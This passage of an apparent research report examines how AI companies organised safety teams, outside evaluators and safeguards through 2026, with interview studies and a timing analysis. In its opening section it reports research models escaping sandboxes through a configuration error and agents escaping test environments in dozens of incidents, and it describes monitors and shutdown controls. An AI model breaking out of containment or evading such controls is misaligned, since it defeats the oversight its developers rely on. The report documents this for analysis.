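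In September OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company responded to this second escape with a second pause, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it fixed the error. The monitoring worked this time, but the sandbox had failed again, a month after OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its research environments.

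During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. In part of a safety case for an AI model, the developer might claim that the model cannot reach the internet during training. The developer would support this claim with records of attempts to break out, then explain what would happen if the barriers failed anyway. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents "should be required" before a lab continues any relevant frontier training run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

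By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had arranged its safeguards in three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses the job. A central control room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the control room goes down. Before employees can use a model with internet access, staff test whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors would catch it if it did not. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI did not claim its sandboxes were impossible to breach. The company said it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra,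 until they met its standards.

A compulsory review gives a step in the process, rather than a team, some authority over launches. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team and Google's Responsible Innovation team had less authority in practice, because managers could overrule or ignore them. But if OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, they can presumably also let a model pass a review without real scrutiny. The Safety Advisory Group also settles internal disagreements over whether to tell the public about an incident.

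On the day OpenAI described these safeguards, California's attorney general announced that the state had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. California asked the court to order safeguards, and founding a new safety team would not alone have met that demand.

### Google moves 90 people out of DeepMind

Google's safety staff moved away from the people who build its models after a change of leadership. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Demis Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind and become its chairman, as well as chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai. Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's handling of Timnit Gebru's paper in 2020,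 left to found a company, though a spokesperson said his departure was unconnected to the leadership change.

DeepMind was under commercial pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and several leading researchers had gone to rivals, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Pichai told staff in a memo, "We have to accelerate all this work". Some DeepMind employees saw the change as a further loss of influence for the once-independent laboratory, because Hassabis had been a chief executive and his successor was not.

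Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal, which had seen an internal email and message-board discussions, reported that Google would move DeepMind's "AI responsibility" team to the global affairs division. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the team had roughly 90 people and would move in early September. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. It therefore combined the work of a catastrophic-risk team with some of the work of a responsible-AI team.

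Members feared they would lose contact with the developers of Gemini and no longer know which questions to ask. They also thought the move would make their research less independent and threats harder to detect. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Those requests are better evidence of real worry than complaints on a message board, because changing teams has drawbacks for the person who asks.

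Google denied that its safety work would suffer. It said that many teams across the company worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing them together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This argument has some merit, because Trust and Safety, which had absorbed most of Responsible Innovation in 2024, was by one account already in global affairs, so the 90 would be joining colleagues with similar jobs. But Pichai had moved the Responsible AI teams into DeepMind in April 2024 to put them closer to where Google builds its models, and the 2026 move gave up that advantage for this team.

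The division is also an awkward choice because global affairs handles Google's lobbying. If the team found that long conversations with Gemini made some users more isolated, legislators who wanted to regulate chatbots could use the result, and the team would be in the same division as the people arguing against them. Google could reduce the problem by guaranteeing the team early access to unreleased models, enough computing power to test them, and the freedom to publish what it finds. How well Google kept those promises would show more about the move than the team's position in the company.

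The relocation fits a change of leader and a general reorganisation. The team moved about a month after Hassabis gave up executive control, while Google was merging DeepMind more closely with the rest of the company. Public attention explains much less, because OpenAI faced the same alarm in the same weeks and moved its safety staff in the opposite direction, closer to research. Both companies said their changes would strengthen safety, but critics of both said the changes would make safety staff less independent.

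### METR's staff at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September essay that every frontier lab should give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trained its models and the finished models themselves. He committed Anthropic to giving this access whatever its rivals did. The company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which labs pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

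Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

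METR can publish its findings without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in certain categories. The categories are agreed in advance, though Anthropic decides what falls into them. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected that comparison in September. He argued that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave them, and that METR was not independent enough. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. Gyges wrote that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. His point about authority is the hardest to answer, because the law requires banks to accept examiners, while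 METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

The first published result of the access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but cannot check whether it would have led them to the same conclusions.

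Even in this form, the report led to calls for regulation and to worry about how close the leading labs were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An internal team that reached the same conclusions would probably have needed the company's permission to publish them.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

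Altman followed Anthropic with a similar promise of "employee-like access" on 12 September. OpenAI had used outside testers since GPT-4. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers then had to submit their work for the company's approval before publishing anything, and the company treated results from unreleased models as confidential. In early 2026 several labs also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on condition that the labs approved which non-public information it disclosed.

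OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms varied a good deal.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures its own tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
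| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. But it sends its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there directly. The committee, which can delay a launch, therefore gets test results from a group that does not report to a research executive.

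Apollo's people can talk freely to OpenAI employees on an approved list, but if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the discussion becomes substantive. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called this right to explain its own limitations an essential part of the agreement.

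Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because staff "tell you what you're missing". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and welcomed the voluntary pilots, but concluded that they did not meet the September pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

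OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expected to work more closely with assessors over time.

OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Afterwards the three said they feared that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators, and Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" after the terms were published. Losing his job may have inclined him to judge OpenAI harshly, but the terms that Transluce and Apollo published support his claim. Outside evaluators still depend on people inside the company who know where to look, so cuts to a safety team can also make outside evaluations less effective.

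### Procedures and outside access instead of teams

OpenAI responded to public attention in 2023 by founding the Superalignment and Preparedness teams. Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have founded a comparable team after the Hugging Face disclosure in 2026. OpenAI responded with pauses, monitors, reviews and assessors, and Anthropic brought in METR. This suggests that companies now respond to attention with procedures and outside access rather than a new named team.

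The change in what people feared probably explains part of this. In 2023 they feared systems that did not exist yet, and a company could respond by setting up a research group. By August 2026 they were worried about a sandbox that had failed, which called for better sandboxes and a way to switch models off quickly. Announcing a named team had also become less convincing, because anyone who remembered Superalignment would want somebody outside the company to check the next promise.

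The alarm over Hugging Face probably sped up the use of outside assessors, which laws and earlier agreements had already begun. OpenAI's outside testing and METR's exercise with several labs both came before July, and California's SB 53 already required large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators had taken part in their risk assessments. Altman's promise also followed Anthropic's, so competition for a reputation as the safer lab may have mattered as much as public pressure.

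The pauses are the hardest part of this record to dismiss as show. Decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan described it, leaves daily work undisturbed, but OpenAI stopped its most important work for eleven days during a race with Anthropic. The outside assessors are easier to dismiss, because a company can present them to investors and legislators while deciding what the assessors may see.

These agreements are also easier to drop than a team. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If a lab let such an agreement lapse, nobody would lose a job, and newspapers would not report that the lab had disbanded a team. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. That support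 might make the evaluators harder to remove.

Around the start of December, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a partly machine-written summary. At each limit, every lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. Altman and Brockman argued that a lab that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or what a lab would have to do to pass.

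## What studies of the people in these teams have found

Company announcements and leaks show when a safety team opened or closed, but rarely what its members could get done. Since 2019, several groups of researchers have tried to find out by interviewing people who do this work, nearly all of them in responsible AI.

### How the jobs began

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at well-known technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. Fifteen led teams or held senior posts that included some responsibility for ethics, and the other two were outspoken employees who managed nobody. The researchers called them "ethics owners" because technology companies say that whoever is responsible for a project "owns" it.

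Nearly all the ethics owners named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. That pressure came from scandals such as Cambridge Analytica and from revelations about biased face recognition and battlefield AI. This is the most direct interview evidence for the view that companies create these jobs because the public is watching. But the ethics owners did not see themselves as public relations staff. One had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out business customers. A later report, *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020), found that such staff had trouble showing results because companies had no way to measure them. The staff also found it easier to argue for changes that limited a harm than for changes that benefited users.

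Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 about their work on responsible AI. One of the researchers, Rumman Chowdhury, later ran Twitter's ethics team. Eleven of those interviewed did this work on top of their official jobs, and fourteen did it alone. Some had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews.

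Interviewees said that bad press was the most common reason their organisations acted. Some used the threat of it, asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica found out about a problem. However, organisations set up several full-time teams only after volunteers had checked models that were close to release and found possible bias. A team's founding date may therefore show when managers agreed to pay for work that employees had already started, which makes it a less reliable sign of what prompted the work.

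### Three obstacles inside companies

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. The interviewees' coworkers were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but three things got in the way.

The first was the product launch. Product managers controlled the time and money that a safety check needed, and their own success depended on releasing products quickly. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would back her team if it got in the way of a launch. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model. Engineers can choose other data if a reviewer finds a problem with it during design, but a week before launch they have to either collect new data, retrain the model and repeat the tests, or release the product anyway. Interviewees had better experiences when they could review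 a product early. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product.

The second obstacle was measurement. Companies rewarded staff for results such as revenue or monthly users, but the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing users down, and he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers also asked what score would make a model fair enough, perhaps 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no standard for answering them.

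The third problem was constant reorganisation. Ethics staff could seldom give orders, so they depended on knowing whom to ask. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. After each reorganisation, staff have to rebuild the relationships they rely on to get things done, which gives some support to the fears of the DeepMind team that Google moved in 2026.

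As a result, individuals took the risk of objecting. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower one day, without protection. Ali and colleagues found that people from marginalised groups often felt this pressure more strongly, and many interviewees mentioned what had happened to Timnit Gebru at Google. Rakova and colleagues also heard about stress from their interviewees, some of whom had left their organisations by October 2020. The researchers did not report how many had left or why.

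Some of the people these teams were supposed to influence did not know the teams existed. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. Six replies are far too few for an estimate, but they fit what a director at one large company told the researchers. He said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and fairness problems rarely came up. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

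### What wins support

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023, while technology companies were cutting responsible-AI staff. Several had been through layoffs. The interviewees' strongest argument for getting a company to act was legal risk. A public crisis also gave them power, but only temporarily.

This suggests that what a team does during a crisis greatly affects whether its work lasts. If it gets the company to require a review before every release, that review may still be there when managers have lost interest, whereas a team that spends those months answering questions from the press may achieve little of lasting use. Ahlawat and colleagues found that reviews before release were becoming routine, even though the teams themselves could be "wiped out overnight".

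Appeals to reputation are less dependable than appeals to law. One ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a company a lot of it. That argument works best when managers can imagine a scandal, so it probably becomes less persuasive as they forget the last one. It may also lead a company to do only what outsiders can see. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which companies adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or only when doing so suited their business.

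Customer demand can be more persuasive because it affects sales directly. In two studies in the same review, work on explaining how a model reaches its decisions gained support once customers asked for it.

### From improvised tests to routine procedures

The review by Deng and colleagues is the broadest account of this work so far. They found 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, that collected evidence from people in industry. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants.

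In the early studies, most of the work was improvised. Many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had were usually responding to a public incident or to one determined colleague. According to the review, *Owning Ethics* describes organisations that told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. Other developers came across bias by accident, or started checking for it after what one study called "water cooler conversations".

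Studies published from 2023 onwards describe something more orderly:

- Specialists had set up regular procedures for fairness testing, and some teams looked for bias in their data before they built a model.
- Companies had created jobs such as responsible-AI engineer, AI ethics specialist and policy analyst.
- Staff kept records of model failures that users reported, and for some of them good documentation was now part of their performance targets.
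- Some large companies had added responsible-AI checks to their purchasing and product development.

Some of this change may come from whom the researchers interviewed. They published two such studies in 2019 and 49 in 2024, and specialists became easier to find once companies had created jobs for them. Vaast, whose study the review includes, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. This supports the review's conclusion, although the study measured their perceptions and not how many tests their companies ran.

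The date of the change is also less certain than it looks. Rakova and colleagues published their interviews more than a year after conducting them, and other researchers probably took about as long. Much of what appeared in 2023 must therefore describe 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT was released. So companies had probably begun to formalise the work before public attention surged, and they continued while several were cutting the teams that did it.

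More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Staff described severe understaffing and said product teams' deadlines left time only for superficial checks. Some said colleagues avoided the work and chose better-resourced projects. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report some improvement as companies created dedicated jobs, but still found far fewer people working on responsible AI than on model development.

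The figure of 120 shows how common the complaint is, but not how serious the problem is at any one company. It also has no comparison group, and people who work on computer security or accessibility for disabled customers might well say that launches come first too. Still, the complaint appears in studies from 2019 to 2025, in many kinds of company, and from people in very different jobs, so it is hard to explain as the grievance of a few unhappy teams.

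### Why procedures can outlast teams

The review's two main findings were that companies were making the work more formal and that they still gave it low priority. These are compatible because a procedure is much easier to keep than a team. Once a test is required before launch, removing it takes a decision that somebody may later have to defend. A team needs salaries every year, and its influence depends on relationships that a reorganisation can break.

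A team can make itself look unnecessary. Suppose eight people write a fairness test and persuade their company to require it for every new model. At first they run it themselves, but within two years they turn it into a tool that product engineers can use without help. A manager who needs to save money then sees that the test would continue without them.

The company would lose the team's judgement about what the results mean. In one study that Deng and colleagues describe, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This often fails because other information, such as occupation, can reveal much the same thing. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A company could run such tests before every launch and learn almost nothing from them,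 which is a form of decoupling.

Procedures also become outdated. Many fairness tests were designed for models that make a single decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Practitioners struggled to define a fair answer from a chatbot, which can respond in an almost unlimited number of ways. Someone has to notice that the old test no longer fits and write a new one, and a product engineer with a deadline has little reason to.

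At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups of participants argued that companies should do more than test their products. They said a company should first ask whether a product needs AI at all, and that people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, should be able to veto the product without being overruled.

There is less direct evidence that these jobs are insecure than the length of the review by Deng and colleagues suggests. The review cites three studies for the point, including the one by Ali and colleagues and the one by Rakova and colleagues. *Minimum Viable Ethics* adds some separate support, since the review does not cite it. None of this research followed a large number of teams over time, so it cannot show what share of them survived.

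### What companies do before a law arrives

Deng and colleagues report that people who do this work often cite the law to win staff and money. Even before a law takes effect, the prospect of regulation has led companies to write internal policies, create jobs and set up reviews. The legal argument works especially well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments, because managers there are used to paying for protection against legal risk.

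Studies of practitioners' concerns suggest a similar pattern. Four surveys in the review asked practitioners to rank concerns, and privacy came first in all four. Privacy is also the area with the best-established law, including the European Union's data protection regulation of 2018. Fairness and transparency, which were less covered by law at the time, ranked differently across the surveys.

Yet a law does not necessarily produce a capable team. Finance, recruitment and healthcare have long had rules on discrimination or privacy. Deng and colleagues report that organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the experts or support to do it properly. They call this "symbolic compliance" and compare it to the sociologist Lauren Edelman's findings on American personnel departments. When anti-discrimination law was vague, employers set up procedures,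 which courts accepted as evidence of good conduct even where little had changed.

Research on corporate privacy offers a more hopeful view of vague laws. Bamberger and Mulligan, whose work Rakova and colleagues discuss, found that because companies were uncertain what privacy rules required, they relied on the judgement of their own privacy professionals, which gave those people more power. Either outcome is possible, and which one occurs probably depends largely on whether a regulator looks at the results or only checks that a procedure exists. One ethics owner in *Owning Ethics* even thought the absence of regulation made the work easier to organise.

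Deng and colleagues want regulators to make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. They also want rules that encourage or require dedicated roles, training and a clear way to raise concerns with senior managers. The California and New York laws of 2025 do not require a dedicated team. Companies that build teams because they expect a law may cut them if the law turns out to be weaker than they feared, but the studies in the review do not test this.

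### Whom the studies leave out

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but those who saw the worst failures may have signed the strictest agreements. Rakova and colleagues found some interviewees by asking earlier ones to recommend others, which tends to bring in people who know and agree with each other.

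Some of the researchers also have a stake in the subject. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in 2023. All nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing. One of Ali's co-authors worked at Google Research. Their employers might prefer a story of steady progress, but both papers report many unflattering findings about the industry, so any such influence was limited. A more practical problem is that the review gives two figures for the share of studies that included participants from the United States, about 80 percent in one place and 38 percent in another.

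These studies include almost no staff who work on catastrophic risks. Most studies in the review concern older, predictive AI rather than systems that generate text or images, and Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) comes closest to such a study. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with participants who included current and former research scientists at frontier companies. One part of each interview covered organisational matters such as deployment decisions, but the study was mainly about whether AI will take over AI research, so it is little help in judging how safety teams get staff, computing power or access to unreleased models.

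People at OpenAI have complained of rushed testing and repeated reshuffles, so two of the obstacles that Ali and colleagues found probably apply to catastrophic-risk teams too. Measurement may be less of a problem for a team like Preparedness, because a written danger threshold gives engineers a target score, which fairness researchers often could not provide. But such a team still cannot easily prove that its work prevented a disaster.

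Staff counts would help to check what people say in interviews, but companies have published few useful ones, even when they claimed to be adding staff, as Google and Microsoft did. Job advertisements are a poor substitute because they show only that a company hoped to hire. They also miss people who move into the work from other jobs, as seven of Rakova's 26 interviewees had, and would miss the eleven who had no official role in it. Job titles are little help either, since some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed were called simply "Researcher", "Engineer" or "Program Manager".

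## Whether team changes follow public attention

Most corporate safety teams with a known founding date began within about a year of a jump in public attention to AI harm. Closures show no such pattern. Both findings come from comparing the dates of peaks in attention with the dates of team changes, and both are based on few cases.

### When attention peaked

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) provides the longest monthly record of AI-risk news. Shen collected Wall Street Journal articles that contained both an AI term and a word such as "risk", "threat" or "fear", and found 7,787 among the 387,051 published from 2016 to 2025. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025. The filter is loose. For example, it included an article on Harvard's endowment that mentioned AI in one place and threats to universities in another.

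Shen then sorted the articles by topic and built monthly series for four kinds of harm: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental damage. Apart from a cluster of peaks in 2018, all four were fairly flat until late 2022 and fluctuated much more after that.

Other studies also identify 2018 as a turning point. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) analysed 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. They found that coverage grew rapidly in the mid-2010s and became more critical. They also found that it declined after 2018, as Ryazanov and colleagues note.

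These studies and the evidence on later years suggest four dates:

- March 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Shen links the 2018 cluster to privacy scandals, military and employment risks, and early attempts to govern AI.
- December 2022, the first full month after ChatGPT's launch. This is the start of a rise and not a true peak, because coverage stayed high.
- November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, just after President Biden's executive order. Both events helped push up Shen's misinformation series, which mostly follows news about AI policy. Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI also rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).
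- September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and a similar resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million.

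The evidence for the last date is the weakest because Shen's record stops in 2025 and a single post's reach depends partly on luck. Lichtenberg points out that people may share a warning mainly because others already have. But legislators reacted too, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes growing pressure on Congress to act that month.

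Web search data is less useful for dating peaks in attention. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and then dropped back overnight. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* found no convincing reason, and a change that abrupt may come from how Google collects the data. Polls are too infrequent to date a peak to the month. In 2026, the clearest changes were in polls about data centres, and much of that worry was about electricity bills.

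None of these records separates attention to bias from attention to catastrophe month by month, so the same four dates have to serve for both kinds of team. Shen's method gave no weight to discrimination or to failures of AI systems, the category that includes loss of control. Broader figures give some idea of the balance. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports that 50.9 percent of articles in North American news about AI's harms dealt with societal risks and 6.7 percent with existential ones. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* reports that 2023 was the first year in which more newspaper articles about apocalypse mentioned AI than nuclear concerns. Attention to catastrophe therefore rose late and from a low base, while attention to social harms remained much larger.

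### The team changes

The table lists changes to company safety teams between January 2016 and November 2026 that can be dated to the month, or nearly so. It excludes boards, review panels, outside councils, and layoffs that did not end a team. OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams count as catastrophic-risk teams because they dealt with AGI, although they mainly gave advice. "Dissolved" includes teams whose members the company reassigned.

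| Month | Team | Kind | Change | Months since last peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | DeepMind Ethics & Society | Responsible AI | Founded | No earlier peak |
| May 2018 | Facebook's AI ethics team | Responsible AI | Founding announced | 2 |
| June to December 2018 | Google Responsible Innovation | Responsible AI | Founded | 3 to 9 |
| December 2018 | Salesforce's ethical-use office | Responsible AI | Founded | 9 |
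| July 2023 | OpenAI Superalignment | Catastrophic risk | Founded | 7 |
| October 2023 | OpenAI Preparedness | Catastrophic risk | Founded | 10 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI Mission Alignment | Catastrophic risk | Founded | 10 |
| February 2021 | Google Ethical AI | Responsible AI | Merged into a larger centre | 35 |
| June 2022 | Meta Responsible AI | Responsible AI | Moved to Social Impact | 51 |
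| October 2022 | Microsoft Ethics and Society | Responsible AI | Most members moved | 55 |
| January 2024 | Google Responsible Innovation | Responsible AI | Most members moved to Trust and Safety | 2 |
| April 2024 | Google's Responsible AI teams | Responsible AI | Moved to DeepMind | 5 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's safety teams | Catastrophic risk | Moved under research | 32 |
| September 2026 | DeepMind's AI responsibility team | Both | Moved to global affairs | 0 |
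| September 2022 | Meta Responsible Innovation | Responsible AI | Dissolved | 54 |
| November 2022 | Twitter's ethics team | Responsible AI | Dissolved | 56 |
| March 2023 | Microsoft Ethics and Society | Responsible AI | Dissolved | 3 |
| November 2023 | Meta Responsible AI | Responsible AI | Dissolved | 0 |
| May 2024 | OpenAI Superalignment | Catastrophic risk | Dissolved | 6 |
| October 2024 | OpenAI AGI Readiness | Catastrophic risk | Dissolved | 11 |
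| Early 2026 | OpenAI Mission Alignment | Catastrophic risk | Dissolved | 26 or 27 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI Preparedness | Catastrophic risk | Dissolved (OpenAI disputes this) | 32 |

At least six other teams have no reliable founding month: Google's Ethical AI, Microsoft's Ethics and Society, Meta's two later teams, Twitter's ethics team and OpenAI's AGI Readiness.

### A comparison with chance

If attention had no effect on timing, the share of team changes soon after a peak should roughly match the share of months soon after a peak. Here "soon after" means within a six-month window that starts with the peak month. The last of the four windows has run for only three months, so together they cover 21 of the 131 months, or 16 percent. By chance, about 1.1 of the seven foundings would fall inside them. The actual number is one or two, depending on when in 2018 Google founded Responsible Innovation.

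A company may well need more than six months to agree on a team, find a leader and hire people. Twelve-month windows cover 38 of the 131 months, or 29 percent. The table gives this report's own counts for both six-month and twelve-month windows.

| Change | Cases | Six months: expected by chance | Six months: actual | Twelve months: expected by chance | Twelve months: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
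| Responsible-AI teams founded | 4 | 0.6 | 1 or 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Catastrophic-risk teams founded | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Teams moved or merged | 7 | 1.1 | 3 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Responsible-AI teams dissolved | 4 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Catastrophic-risk teams dissolved | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |

Six of the seven foundings fall within the twelve-month windows. If the foundings were independent, a result that strong would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. But they were not independent. OpenAI founded all three catastrophic-risk teams, and three of the four responsible-AI teams date from 2018, when companies were reacting to the same few scandals and protests. The pattern is closer to two bursts of attention, each followed by a burst of foundings. This suggests a link, but two such matches could easily be coincidence. The longer window also looks better partly because it was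 tried second, after the shorter one had shown almost nothing.

If teams are for show, companies should close them once attention falls, so the relevant months are those after a wave of attention rather than during it. Two stretches fall between 12 and 23 months after the latest peak: March 2019 to February 2020, and November 2024 to October 2025. Together they make up 18 percent of the period studied. Of the eight dissolutions, 1.5 would be expected to fall there by chance, but none did.

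Public attention never returned to its old level after 2022, so the record offers few chances to see what companies do when it falls. The Wall Street Journal's share of AI-risk articles was far higher in 2025 than before ChatGPT, and 102 witnesses appeared at congressional hearings on AI in 2025. Across 75 countries, mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose by 21.3 percent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025). OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024. Six of the eight dissolutions came after ChatGPT's launch, when more people were paying attention to AI's harms than at any time in the 2010s. The other two, at Meta and Twitter, came after more than four years without a peak in attention, so a recent fall cannot have triggered them either.

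The three relocations close to a peak were all at Google. The last is weak evidence that team changes follow public attention, because the press reported in late August 2026, before Coxon's post, that Google planned to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team.

### How fragile the result is

Filling in the missing founding dates could overturn the result for foundings. Google's Ethical AI team began in 2017, outside every window. If the other five teams with missing dates also began outside the windows, only six of 13 foundings would fall inside one, instead of six of seven, and a count at least that high would occur by chance about one time in seven.

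The choice of peaks matters more for closures. Shen also lists the passage of the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, among the events behind months of high attention. Counting that month as a peak would put the closure of Superalignment inside a six-month window. Dating the 2026 peak to July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, would add the closure of Preparedness. With both changes, four of the eight closures would fall within six months of a peak, compared with 1.6 expected by chance. That would suggest that companies close teams when public attention is high, the reverse of what critics suspect.

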